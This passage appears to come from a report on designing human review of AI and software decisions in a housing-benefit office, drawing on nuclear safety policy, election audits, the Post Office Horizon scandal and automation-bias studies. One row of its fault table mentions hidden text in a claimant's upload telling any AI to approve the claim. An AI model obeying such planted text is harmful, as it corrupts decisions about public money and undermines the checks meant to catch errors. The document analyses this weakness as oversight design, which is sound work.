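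Programmers and reviewers may also work from the same faulty handbook. Someone therefore has to decide a few claims directly from the legislation, though not every reviewer needs to read it.

A single vendor may supply the scanner, the decision software, the reviewers' tool and the monthly accuracy report. If the vendor treats the scanned figures as correct when compiling the report, the report will never show a scanning error. The agency should compile its own accuracy figures or hire someone with no stake in the result to do it.

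Performance targets are easy to overlook because they do not appear in system diagrams. A reviewer who must close a file every ten minutes will not read 40 pages, even if the procedure requires it. Managers may also set the software's threshold to limit spending and then judge officials by the same spending figure. The software and the officials then both tend towards refusal, even though they exchange no data.

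The grid below applies this to the housing supplement. Its entries are illustrative, based on reasoning and not measurement. At the office, officials approve decisions on screen, blind reviewers work from the claimant's papers and the handbook, and a second AI model from another company also relies on the handbook. Each month an outside team re-decides a sample of claims using bank statements and the text of the law. Claimants can also appeal.

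| Fault | Approval on screen | Blind review | Second AI model | Outside sample | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The scanner misreads a payslip | No | Yes | Only if it reads the image itself | Yes | If it led to a refusal |
| The employer printed the wrong wage | No | No | No | Yes, from bank statements | If it led to a refusal |
| The summary leaves out a letter | No | Yes | Only if it reads the whole file | Yes | If it led to a refusal |
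| The handbook misstates the income limit | No | No | No | Yes, from the law | Only if the appeal body consults the law |
| An update treats four-weekly pay as monthly pay | Unlikely | Yes | Probably | Yes | No, it produces wrongful grants |
| Hidden text in an upload tells any AI to approve | Unlikely | Yes | Doubtful, since it may obey too | Yes | No, the claimant gains |
| Managers press for fewer grants | No | Less often | Not if they also set its threshold | Yes, if the team reports elsewhere | If the claimant persists |

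The fault with four-weekly pay shows how an error can go unnoticed. Someone who receives 1,550 every four weeks earns about 1,679 in an average month, which is over the limit of 1,600. The software treats the 1,550 as monthly pay and grants the supplement, and the claimant has no reason to object.

The grid also shows where more money would be wasted. A second blind reviewer would not help catch errors caused by the handbook, but giving the existing reviewer the text of the law would. The outside sample can find every fault listed, but only after a decision has gone out. Before then, nothing in this office reliably stops an error caused by the employer, the handbook or the managers.

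### Separate displays and controls in nuclear plants

An agency will rarely know how likely its software and reviewers are to fail together. Nuclear regulators have the same difficulty with the digital systems that shut down and cool a reactor in an emergency. These systems run on ordinary software, not AI. A plant has several copies, but identical copies all contain the same programming errors.

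The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had a policy on such common-cause failures since 1993. The staff paper *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (SECY-22-0076; Dorman, 2022) proposed a four-point revision. The company applying for a licence or a change must assess whether the plant has enough different lines of defence, and must analyse each common-cause failure it can foresee. It must then show that it can prevent or manage the failure, or that the failure poses little risk. If it cannot, it must provide a "diverse means", another way to protect the plant that the same fault is unlikely to disable. The control room must also have displays and manual controls independent of the digital system, so that operators can still perform critical functions such as removing heat from the core.

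The staff wanted to let companies use risk calculations to justify fewer automatic backups. The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body, asked them to extend this to the displays and controls, but they declined. Dorman replied that without separate displays and controls, operators could not run the critical functions by hand if a common fault disabled the software. A plant can still ask for an exemption.

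For the most important systems, the staff also declined to accept calculations based on the assumption that good design had made a common-cause failure less probable. They did not think there was enough experience to estimate that probability reliably. A company can instead assume a pessimistic probability and calculate how much it would add to the risk. An agency should be equally wary of a business case based on a low correlation between its software's errors and its reviewers' errors.

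This was the staff's proposal. The NRC released its response on 25 May 2023 in a staff requirements memorandum, *SRM-SECY-22-0076*. Veil wrote to the reactor staff about the change in *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*. An official citing the policy as a precedent should take the wording from the staff requirements memorandum.

Two features of the staff's proposal would suit a benefit office. The first is that operators need controls as well as displays, so that they can act without the software when they know it is wrong. A reviewer with the original payslips has the equivalent of a separate display, as election officials do with paper ballots, but she also needs a way to start or stop a payment when the software does not. The second is a written explanation of why a fault that disables the main system is unlikely to disable the backup. An auditor could ask an agency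 for the same explanation, and a completed fault grid would be a reasonable start.

The comparison has a weak point. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish railway system in which the signals turn red if two programs disagree, which is safe because trains can wait. A benefit office has no answer that is safe for everyone while it settles a disagreement, because a tenant may not be able to wait for her rent money. Detecting the fault is therefore a smaller part of the office's task than of the railway's.

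### When duplication helps and when it harms

The political scientist Martin Landau defended duplication in government in his 1969 paper *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*, though a second way of deciding the same claim looks like waste to a finance department. The paper begins with a pilot who landed safely with an impaired rudder by using other features of the aircraft, and Landau thought government should have similar reserves. In a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable* (2022), he draws on the mathematician John von Neumann to argue that reliability grows much faster than the number of duplicates. With the figures used above, each extra reviewer who independently misses 20% of errors cuts wrong decisions to a fifth, from 5% of claims to 1%, then to 0.2% and 0.04%.

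Landau also argued that an organisation reduced to the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect its own errors (quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly*, 2021). For example, an agency with only one way of reading a payslip has no second reading to compare with the first. This argument is harder to answer than the one about reliability because it does not depend on perfect independence.

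Scott Sagan argued the opposite in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), warning that the guards the United States quickly added at its nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001 could increase the risks they were meant to reduce. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) lists his three reasons as common-mode error, social shirking and overcompensation. Common-mode error is the shared failure described throughout this section. The other two concern how people behave once they know a backup exists.

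Shirking means making less effort because you count on someone else. Suppose one careful reviewer misses 20% of the machine's errors, and the agency adds a second. If both are equally careful and work independently, together they miss 4%. But if each relaxes and misses half, together they miss 25%, more than the first reviewer missed alone. Adding the second reviewer helps only if each misses less than about 45%.

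Overcompensation means that the organisation takes more risks because it feels protected. Suppose managers trust the reviewer enough to extend the software to harder claims, and its error rate rises from 5% to 10%. If she still misses 20% of the errors, wrong decisions will get through on 2% of claims instead of 1%. An auditor who looks only at her catch rate will not notice the increase, because that rate has not changed.

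The evidence for Sagan's argument is weaker than its logic. Ghaffarzadegan simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of the three hypotheses. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) modelled agencies that choose how hard to work and may not share their political superior's aims, and found that several such agencies can do a job worse than one. Both results depend on the models' assumptions. Bunn's *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* added further drawbacks of extra guards and cited some evidence from interviews that these drawbacks had appeared at American plants. Even so, Bunn concluded that these arguments show only that the number of guards needs careful thought, and do not rule out a substantial benefit from more guards.

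Landau's argument for redundancy holds in a public agency when the second judge works from different evidence, is personally answerable for the errors she misses, and can raise disagreements that someone must resolve. Sagan's warning applies when the two judges share a source, when each can assume the other has done the reading, or when managers treat the second signature as permission to automate more. An agency can tell which applies by measuring the combined catch rate and the software's own error rate before and after it adds a reviewer. If wrong decisions have not decreased, it should check whether the judges share a source of error or are making less effort before it pays for a third judge.

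## Keeping a record the software cannot change

When two judges make the same error, the case file is often the source. Suppose the housing office scans payslips, keeps only the extracted figures and shreds the originals. When the warehouse worker appeals, the reviewer finds only the misread income of 4,110. She can redo the calculation by hand and will still refuse the claim, because the earliest entry she can read already contains the scanner's mistake.

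American election officials faced an extreme form of this problem after 2002, when many of them bought touchscreen machines that kept votes only in electronic memory. Nobody could see what the machine stored when a voter touched a name. Rivest (2008), in *On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems*, concluded that no meaningful audit of such records was possible. Officials could test the machines or read the program, but they could not compare a stored vote with the voter's choice. The same argument applies to AI as to the ordinary software these machines ran.

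### Software independence

In 2006, Rivest and Wack proposed a standard for voting systems called software independence. A system meets it if an unnoticed software fault "cannot cause an undetectable change or error in an election outcome". The fault may stay hidden, but people must be able to detect its effect on the result without trusting the software. A system that uses a scanner to count hand-marked paper ballots meets the standard, because people can recount the paper.

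In the strong form, people can also correct the wrong outcome without rerunning the election. A benefit office needs this form. If it kept only a count of the pages the worker sent, it might discover that the software had lost one, but it would have to ask her for that page again, and she may no longer have it. Keeping the pages would let the office correct the decision itself.

Rivest tests a system by imagining an adversary who can secretly replace any of its software, and asking whether that person could change the result without fear of detection. The adversary also represents ordinary programming errors. An auditor can test a benefit office the same way, by supposing that someone rewrote the scanner software, the decision program and the case database. If the office shreds claimants' payslips, that person could refuse 500 claimants without leaving any evidence in the files.

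A paper record protects only the facts written on it. Rivest gives the example of an electronic poll book, which lists the people who have signed in to vote. If it produces no paper record of each voter, nobody can check whether the number of ballots matches the number of voters, even when every ballot is on paper. Similarly, a payslip proves what the worker earned but not when her claim arrived, and that date may decide how many months of arrears the office owes her.

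Agencies sometimes offer a certificate from the vendor instead of a separate record. Rivest objects that checking the installed version can show at most that the machine is running the approved program, which may still contain errors.

### What the definition leaves open

*A Declaration of Software Independence* (Jamroga, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) translated the definition into mathematics and found gaps in it. The definition covers only the software that records votes, counts them and reports the result. It assumes that everything else behaves correctly, including the voters, the officials and the software used in the audit.

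They illustrate the danger with a system in which voters mark paper ballots and a scanner counts them. One trusted official then counts the ballots in private and announces the result if the two totals match. The system is software independent, because a faulty scanner would produce a mismatch. But the official could announce any result he liked, and no voter or observer could tell whether it was correct. The definition of software independence does not specify who must be able to detect the error. A benefit office would have the same weakness if it kept every payslip in a locked room and only the head of the claims department had the key.

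Read literally, the definition also permits an audit that rejects every result, since such an audit never misses a wrong one. Jamroga and colleagues therefore measure two risks, the largest chance that the audit rejects a correct outcome and the largest chance that it accepts a wrong one. Someone who ignored the evidence and rejected results at random 30% of the time would have risks of 30% and 70%. The two risks would add up to 100% at any random rejection rate, so an audit that uses evidence should have a lower total.

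The original wording also doesn't require a good chance of detection. In another of their examples, auditors compare one randomly chosen paper ballot with its scan. If the software altered 3% of the scans, the auditors would have only a 3% chance of noticing, yet the system would still qualify. Similarly, an agency that keeps all its payslips but checks only one file a year could qualify while having little chance of catching an error.

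### How a risk-limiting audit works

Ballot counting has the most developed answer to this last problem. In a risk-limiting audit, people read randomly chosen paper ballots until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won. If they never get that evidence, they count all the ballots by hand. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit leaves a wrong winner in place. *Evidence-Based Elections* (Appel and Stark, 2020) describes the safeguards around the audit, which works roughly as follows.

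1. Officials check that the paper is complete and that nobody has tampered with it. They compare the number of ballots with the signatures in the poll books, inspect the numbered seals on the boxes and read the custody logs.
2. They list how many ballots each box contains, without using the voting system's own count. An operator may have scanned one box twice and another not at all, and the system's count would repeat the mistake.
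3. They commit themselves to the machine's result before anyone knows which ballots the audit will examine.
4. They roll dice in public to start a random number generator, which selects the ballots.
5. People find the selected ballots, read the marks and calculate how strong the evidence is. If it is too weak, they draw more.
6. If the evidence remains too weak, they count every ballot by hand, and that count replaces the machine's result if the two differ.

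The simplest version is a ballot-polling audit, which needs only the paper ballots and the reported result. Lindeman, Stark and Yates describe a widely cited method in *BRAVO*. Suppose the machine reports 55% for Ana and 45% for Ben. The auditors start with a score of 1. They multiply it by 1.1 (0.55 ÷ 0.50) for each ballot they draw for Ana, and by 0.9 (0.45 ÷ 0.50) for each one for Ben. They can stop when the score passes 1 divided by the risk limit, which is 20 for a limit of 5% (*RAIRE*, 2019).

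If Ana and Ben had really tied, the two multipliers would average 1, and the score would behave like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and plays a fair game. The gambler's chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%. If Ben had really won, the odds would be worse than fair. The auditors therefore have at most a 5% chance of wrongly confirming Ana, however often they check the score.

If Ana did win by ten points, her ballots turn up more often and the score tends to grow. Its natural logarithm rises by about 0.005 per ballot on average, which is half the square of the margin. It has to reach ln 20, or about 3, and 3 ÷ 0.005 is 600. Ottoboni, Bernhard and colleagues (2018), in *Bernoulli Ballot Polling*, give the general rule:

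*average number of ballots ≈ 2 × ln(1 ÷ risk limit) ÷ margin²*

A one-point margin is a tenth as large, so the audit needs a hundred times as many ballots, about 60,000. Appel and Stark estimate two minutes per ballot, so the ten-point audit takes about 20 hours of work and the one-point audit about 2,000.

The formula does not include the number of votes cast. Ottoboni and colleagues note that the rule holds only while the sample is a small part of the total, and their simulations show where it becomes less reliable. They also show how much larger the first sample must be to give officials a 90% chance of finishing without a second draw. The table converts their rounded sampling rates into numbers of ballots.

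| Margin | Average by the formula | First sample, 100,000 votes cast | First sample, 1 million | First sample, 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 600 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 5 points | 2,400 | 7,000 | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| 1 point | 60,000 | 62,000 | 142,000 | 166,000 |

In a small, close contest the officials may as well count everything.

Auditors can work much faster if the machine reports how it read each ballot and they can find the matching piece of paper, because they can then compare the machine's reading with their own, ballot by ballot. At a 5% risk limit, Appel and Stark put the number of ballots to check at about 7 divided by the margin if the auditors find no errors, so a one-point margin takes about 700 ballots. For California's 2018 primary for governor, where 8.76 points separated second place from third, they calculate about 80 ballots by comparison and 443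 by polling.

Comparing whole batches is much less efficient. According to Stark (2023), Georgia's 2022 audit tabulated more than 231,000 ballot cards, but a newer method he proposes would have needed about 1,300.

A benefit office can link each machine reading to its document, as election audits do, so that a reviewer who finds 4,110 in the database can go straight to the payslip. It cannot use the same sample sizes, because an election has one outcome to confirm and the office has a separate one for every claimant.

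### Where audits are compulsory

The United States has no national auditing standard, as the Election Assistance Commission's *Election Audits Across the United States* (2025) states. The federal guidelines for voting systems have included software independence since 2021, but they are voluntary.

The Movement Advancement Project's *Risk Limiting Audits Required* (2026) counts 16 states that conduct risk-limiting audits, but that total includes states that only allow them or are running a pilot. As of June 2026, it lists seven states that require them: Colorado, Georgia, Maryland, Nevada, Rhode Island, Texas and Virginia. Pennsylvania conducts them, though the list cites no statute. Connecticut is running a pilot in 2026 and will require the audits from 2027, under a law signed on 19 May 2026.

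Some of these duties are very recent. The Texas requirement applies to elections after 31 August 2026 with at least one statewide race or measure, according to Verified Voting, a group that campaigns for such audits. Maryland must now audit at least one statewide contest after each statewide election, according to the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2025). *Chapter 321*, the Maryland General Assembly act that requires this manual check of paper records, also made the state's previously compulsory automated software audit optional.

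Georgia's law lowers the risk limit from 8% in 2024 to 6% in 2026 and at most 5% from 2028, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures. Appel and Stark want legislators to set the limit, because an election official who could choose it might appear to have a conflict of interest.

### Voters who do not read their ballots

An audit of paper ballots depends on the paper showing what the voter wanted. With a ballot-marking device, the voter chooses on a touchscreen and the machine prints the ballot. If it prints the wrong name, the auditors will read the wrong name and confirm the wrong result. Only the voter can catch the error, by reading the printout before casting it.

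Few voters read the printed ballot carefully. Appel and Stark cite a study of a 2018 election in Tennessee in which 47% of voters did not look at it. The rest looked for 3.9 seconds on average, although the ballot listed 18 contests. In a mock election with real voters, researchers set the machine to change one vote on every ballot, and 7% of the voters noticed.

They calculate that if a hacked machine alters 5% of the votes in a contest and 7% of the affected voters notice and correct their ballots, 4.65% of the votes remain altered. If each of those votes goes to the rival candidate, the margin moves by 9.3 points. Only about one voter in 285 complains, and none of them can prove that the machine made the mistake. Election officials are unlikely to cancel an election on that evidence.

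People can check the printouts accurately when they have to. In *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?*, Kortum, Byrne and colleagues (2022) altered votes on printed ballots and required participants to look for changes. The participants made four mistakes across 1,440 contests. This experiment measured how well people can check when told to, while the one behind the 7% figure measured what they do by habit, so the two results are compatible. *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question* (2020) draws the same distinction and argues for measuring detection among the voters who review their ballots.

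Campaigners disagree about the remedy. Verified Voting wants polling places to add a deliberate step for checking the printout and to let voters mark ballots by hand if they prefer. Appel and Stark consider the machines unacceptable for general use. On their assumptions, if voters caught 70% of altered votes, a tenfold improvement, 1.5% of all votes would still be altered, enough to decide a close contest. But about one voter in 29 would complain, which would be much harder for an official to ignore. Nobody has yet shown that voters in a busy polling place can catch 70% of alterations, so the case for hand-marked ballots is stronger.

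A benefit office creates the same weakness when it shows claimants a page of extracted data and asks them to tick "these details are correct". If the page wrongly lists the worker's monthly income as 4,110 and she ticks the box, she appears to have confirmed the office's error. It would be better to ask her to type in her monthly pay before she sees the scanned figure, and to send any mismatch to an official. The office should keep the payslip in either case.

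### The Post Office accounts

Britain's Post Office relied on records that the people it accused could not check. From 1999 it installed Horizon, accounting software supplied by Fujitsu, in branches run by self-employed managers known as subpostmasters. Horizon calculated how much cash each branch should hold, and when there was less, the Post Office generally demanded that the manager make up the difference. It prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. More than 900 people were convicted in cases based on Horizon data, including some brought by other authorities.

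The managers' one independent record was the cash itself, which they could count. If the software recorded a customer's deposit of 900 twice, a manager counting her till would find it 900 short of the figure on the screen. The count would show that something was wrong, but not whether the software had recorded a false deposit or somebody had taken the money. To prove which had happened, she would need a separate record of each transaction, such as a signed slip, to compare with Horizon's list.

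In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause shortfalls in branch accounts and that the system's reports did not let managers trace the causes. It also found that Fujitsu staff could change branch data remotely without the manager's knowledge. Fujitsu held the fuller transaction logs, which managers could not access directly. A court that relied on Horizon's figures could therefore repeat the system's errors.

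The law in England and Wales made this more likely. Until 2000, anyone who relied on a computer record in a criminal trial had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule, and the courts returned to a common-law presumption that a computer works unless there is evidence to the contrary. The presumption saves time when nobody disputes a record, but the evidence a subpostmaster needed to dispute one was in logs and error reports that she could not see and might not know existed.

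The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in May 2024, but neither step removed the presumption. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice called for evidence on how criminal courts should treat material produced by software. The call did not itself change the law, so a prosecuting agency should check what has happened since before it relies on the presumption. The agency should disclose known faults and the underlying records to the person it accuses, whether or not the presumption still applies.

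### What to keep, and who should hold it

A benefit office can avoid the managers' position if it keeps enough for someone to rebuild each decision without asking the software what happened.

| What to keep for each case | What a reviewer can find with it | Who should hold it |
|---|---|---|
| The original documents, on paper or as the exact files the claimant sent | Misread, missing or altered evidence | A records office outside the claims department, with copies for the claimant |
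| The inputs as the software received them, including data from other agencies | Whether the error began in the scanner, in a data feed or in the decision | The records office, in storage that the software's operators and vendor cannot overwrite |
| The version of the rules or model, with its settings and thresholds | Whether a wrong rule or an update changed the result | The agency, in a form that an auditor can run without the vendor |
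| The machine output and each official's own decision | Where the judgments diverged, and who changed the answer | The records office |
| The time of arrival, of each decision and of every later change | Late edits, lost months of entitlement and all the cases that a faulty version decided | A separate log that staff can add to but not edit |

Inputs are easy to leave out of the record when another agency supplies them. The software might refuse a worker in May because the tax office has her wages wrong, and the tax office might correct its records in June. A reviewer who looks up her income in July will then see the right figure and wonder why the software refused her. To understand the refusal, he needs the figure that the software received in May.

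A vendor that runs a model on its own computers may replace it without telling the agency. The contract should require the vendor to announce each change and preserve the old version. The agency also has to store the original output, because some AI models can give different answers to the same input, and running the old version again may not reproduce it.

Many claimants now send photographs or digital files, so the office has no paper to lock away. It can compute a digital fingerprint of each file on arrival, a short code that will almost certainly change if anyone alters the file. It should give the code to the claimant and also store it outside the case system. The code cannot restore the original, so the office also needs an untouched copy of the file. It should make the fingerprint and the copy before any software crops, compresses or reads the image.

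Separate storage achieves little if the same administrator can alter the case database, the archive and the log. An auditor should ask for a list of everyone with access to each, and check whether anyone is on all three lists. The auditor should also pick some claims from the post room's own list of arrivals and ask the records office to produce the documents. A sample drawn from the case system would miss any claim that the software had lost.

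The agency should keep these records for as long as the claimant can appeal or the agency can reclaim the money or prosecute. Data protection law does not let it keep personal records indefinitely, so it needs to set a deletion date and should postpone deletion while a dispute is open. If the agency has destroyed the documents, it should not pursue a claimant for a debt when the only remaining evidence is its software's output.

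## Setting the order of human and machine judgment

An official who can open the original payslip can reach the right answer when the software is wrong, but whether she does depends partly on what she sees first. If she sees the software's "refuse" before the payslip, she may read the payslip less carefully or look in it for reasons to agree.

An agency can arrange human and machine judgment in four ways. Under *machine first*, the software decides and an official confirms or changes the decision. Under *human first*, an official records a decision based on the papers, then sees the software's output and may revise the decision. Under *both blind*, an official and the software decide separately, and an arbitrator settles any disagreement. Under *machine sorting*, officials decide every claim, and the software sends the riskiest claims to two officials and the rest to one.

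The table compares them for a hypothetical office that handles 10,000 claims a month, 500 of which the software gets wrong. Confirming an answer on screen takes 3 minutes, reading the file takes 20 and arbitration takes 30. An official who confirms on screen notices 20% of the software's errors. An official who reads the file first correctly decides 80% of the 500 claims the software gets wrong, and makes mistakes on 4% of the others. The sorting software sends a tenth of all claims to two readers.

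| Arrangement | Staff hours a month | Delay | Machine errors detected | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine first | 500 | Minutes | 20% | The official follows a wrong answer |
| Human first | 3,300 | Until someone reads the file | 80%, or 60% if she gives up a quarter of her correct answers | She abandons a right answer, or the output matches her own mistake |
| Both blind | 3,700 | As above, and about 8% of claims also wait for an arbitrator | 80% | Both rely on the same bad evidence, or the arbitrator usually sides with the machine |
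| Machine sorting | 3,700, plus some arbitration | As above, and 10% of claims wait for a second reader | 80% with one reader, 96% with two | The software sends a difficult claim to one reader |

In the last row, the software gives no answer on the claim itself. The percentages in that row are the share of the same 500 claims that at least one reader gets right, and the 96% assumes that the two readers' mistakes are independent.

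Showing officials the software's answer first takes little staff time because they don't read the file. If they did read it, this order would take as much time as having them judge first, and they would still have seen the software's answer before forming their own. The table leaves out the officials' mistakes on claims the software got right, which also affect whether human review improves accuracy overall.

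### Experts who see a wrong answer

The detection rates in the table are assumptions, and each agency has to measure its own. The best experiments on the first row used doctors. Their work differs from a benefit officer's, but they also have to weigh a machine's answer against the evidence in front of them.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 breast X-rays with help from a supposed AI system. They used BI-RADS, a standard set of categories that helps doctors decide what to do next. The system's suggested category was correct for the first ten images, which served as training, and deliberately wrong for 12 of the other 40.

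The least experienced radiologists chose the correct mammogram category 79.7% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the radiologists' society that published the research. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the very experienced, a group of only five.

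All of them had the image in front of them, so access to the original evidence did not protect them from wrong suggestions. The size of the drop needs careful interpretation because it compares results with right and wrong suggestions, and part of it may come from the right ones having helped. Three wrong suggestions in ten is also far more than a screening programme would accept. The experiment remains relevant despite better AI since 2023, because it measured how people respond to a wrong answer, whatever its source.

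Wrong advice from a person can also mislead a reviewer. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice and the researchers labelled some of it as AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy under either label. An agency that shows a second official the first official's decision can therefore expect the first official's errors to make the second less accurate.

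In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) measured how the same people performed without AI, which the radiology experiment could not do. They recruited 259 clinicians in nine American states to choose treatments for hospital patients who were short of breath. Each clinician treated three patients unaided and then six with an AI that estimated the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. Treatment accuracy was 62% when clinicians worked alone and 50% when the AI was wrong.

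Jabbour and colleagues also tested a remedy. For about half the clinicians, the system hid its wrong predictions and displayed a message saying that it deferred to the clinician. Accuracy recovered only partly, and these clinicians left more sick patients untreated than when working alone. They had all ticked a box confirming that the hidden prediction might still be that the patient had the condition, but many seem to have taken the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong.

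If a benefit office hides the machine output only on doubtful claims, an official who knows that the software usually gives an answer will wonder why it is missing. The office should hide the output on every claim that an official is to judge blind, or choose at random which claims to hide it on and tell her so.

Training people to evaluate AI output does not fully protect them from its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average and the others 84.9%;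 after statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. If the three sound recommendations helped both groups equally, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on the cases they affected. About 70% of the doctors chose to use the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a similar trial of warnings. In it, 72 doctors received ChatGPT recommendations, half of them with deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other AI models. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The lights may work less well in practice because models often share errors that arise naturally. The researchers planted the errors in this trial, so the other models had no particular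 reason to share them.

Some recent results look much more reassuring. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in which people examined tissue images with AI help, found automation bias in its purest form about 7% of the time. Time pressure did not make it more frequent but seemed to make it more severe. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which adopting a wrong AI answer made pathologists' judgments worse in only 12 observations, or 0.2%.

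That last figure counts every observation, including those where the AI was right and could not mislead anyone. If an AI is wrong in 2% of cases and misleads its users in 0.2% of all cases, then one in ten of its wrong answers misleads them. An auditor who receives a percentage like this from a vendor should ask how many wrong outputs the reviewers saw.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to an output when it is harder to verify, and that explanations do not reliably reduce this tendency and can increase trust in a wrong recommendation. A benefit office would probably do better to put the payslip one click away than to add a paragraph on why the software refused the claim.

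### Two people at one screen

Two officials working together may not notice more errors than one working alone. In *Automation Bias and Errors*, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) compared two-person crews with individuals in simulated flight tasks that used conventional automation, not AI. The crews were as likely as individuals to miss a problem that the automation failed to report, and as likely to follow a wrong instruction that their other instruments contradicted. Training about automation bias reduced the second kind of error but not the first.

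Because the crews worked from a shared display, the result is evidence against a rule that only requires a second signature on the same screen, but not against having two officials judge a claim separately.

### Answering before seeing the output

Having the official judge a case before consulting the software looks like a sensible compromise, because she forms her own view and the agency still benefits from the software. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) compared this order with the reverse in a randomised trial of 70 American doctors. One group used a customised version of GPT-4 from the start of each case. The other first wrote down its answers using ordinary reference works, then consulted the AI and could revise them.

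The group that had AI from the start scored 85%. The other group scored 75% before consulting the AI and 82% after. The three-point difference in final scores could easily have been chance, as could the difference in time per case (631 seconds against 688). On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the doctors who had AI from the start scored 8.9 points higher.

These results do not show which order protects better against machine errors. The AI on its own scored at least as high as either group, so doctors generally gained by agreeing with it. The trial shows that doctors can benefit from revising their answers. In the group that answered first, scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after the doctor saw the AI's view.

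In the trial, the doctors pasted their own answers into the AI system along with the case. The system was instructed to analyse the case before considering those answers, but transcripts suggested that they influenced its analysis anyway. To keep the machine output independent, an agency should therefore produce and store it before the official's answer enters the system, since an instruction to ignore that answer may not work.

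Changing the order of the two judgments does not help when both contain the same mistake. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes a study in which pathologists misjudged how much of a sample was tumour and the AI gave a similar wrong estimate. The match reinforced their error, an effect called false confirmation. In the housing office, an official might overlook that a payslip covers four weeks rather than a month, see that the software also calculated 1,550 a month, and close the file with more confidence.

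If an office chooses human first, its case system should lock the official's first answer before showing the output, and keep both. The office can then count how often officials change their answers and check a sample of those claims to estimate how often the change was right. It should send remaining disagreements to someone else, because an official who has just defended her own answer is badly placed to settle them. Where a mistake would do irreversible harm, both blind is safer, because the official has no chance to drop a correct answer after seeing the output.

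### The screeners of Allegheny County

People do sometimes reject a machine's incorrect advice. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began giving its child-welfare hotline staff a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls. Software calculated the score from welfare, criminal justice and health records to estimate how likely the authorities were to later remove a child from home or receive another call. Staff then decided whether to open an investigation. If a child's score for removal reached 18, the system labelled the investigation mandatory, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

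Some of the scores were wrong because a technical fault made database queries sometimes return zero for facts that were in the records. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores staff had seen and what staff had done up to December 2017. Most of the displayed scores were correct or close, but enough were wrong to show how staff reacted to errors.

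Hotline staff overrode 34% of all mandatory labels by not investigating the call, and 43% of those that a correct score would not have produced. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. The investigators who visited the families then opened a case for more than half of the underestimated calls they looked into, compared with 15% of the rest, which suggests that the hotline staff had noticed real danger.

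They had several advantages over the doctors in the experiments. They heard the call, which the software did not use. They could look up the family's history in the data system, where the information was correct even when the score had treated it as zero. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that the staff had time to inspect the records and had learned to make these decisions before the score existed. Staff hired later might do less well, since people can lose that skill or never acquire it.

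The radiologists also had the original evidence, but their supposed AI answered the same question from the same image. In Allegheny County, the score estimated future events, while the employee decided whether a call needed investigating now. She could accept the score and still disagree with the label. De-Arteaga and colleagues also note that researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnosis, while forecasting tends to produce the opposite problem, algorithm aversion, in which people ignore a tool after seeing it make mistakes.

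A separate source of information is not enough by itself. Polish counsellors also had one, their brief interviews, but they almost never changed a profile.

The episode is weaker evidence for human review than the overrides suggest. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not assign wrong scores at random, and their benchmark was the corrected score, not the truth about each child. Staff did little to correct scores that were too high, except in the top band, so families still faced investigations they might have avoided with a correct score. The overrides also did not expose the fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff might have found it if the tool had displayed the figures behind each score, but might equally have trusted those figures and stopped opening the records. A county that counted overrides by cause would have had a better chance of noticing the zeros.

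### Why breast screening used two readers

The largest test of machine sorting comes from breast screening. Radiologists look for a few cancers among thousands of mostly normal images, and one tired or hurried reader can miss a faint one. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* explains that European guidelines recommend having two radiologists read each mammogram to find more cancers. In Germany the two read independently, and a consensus conference or arbitration may follow, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. This is the both-blind arrangement, except that both readers are people.

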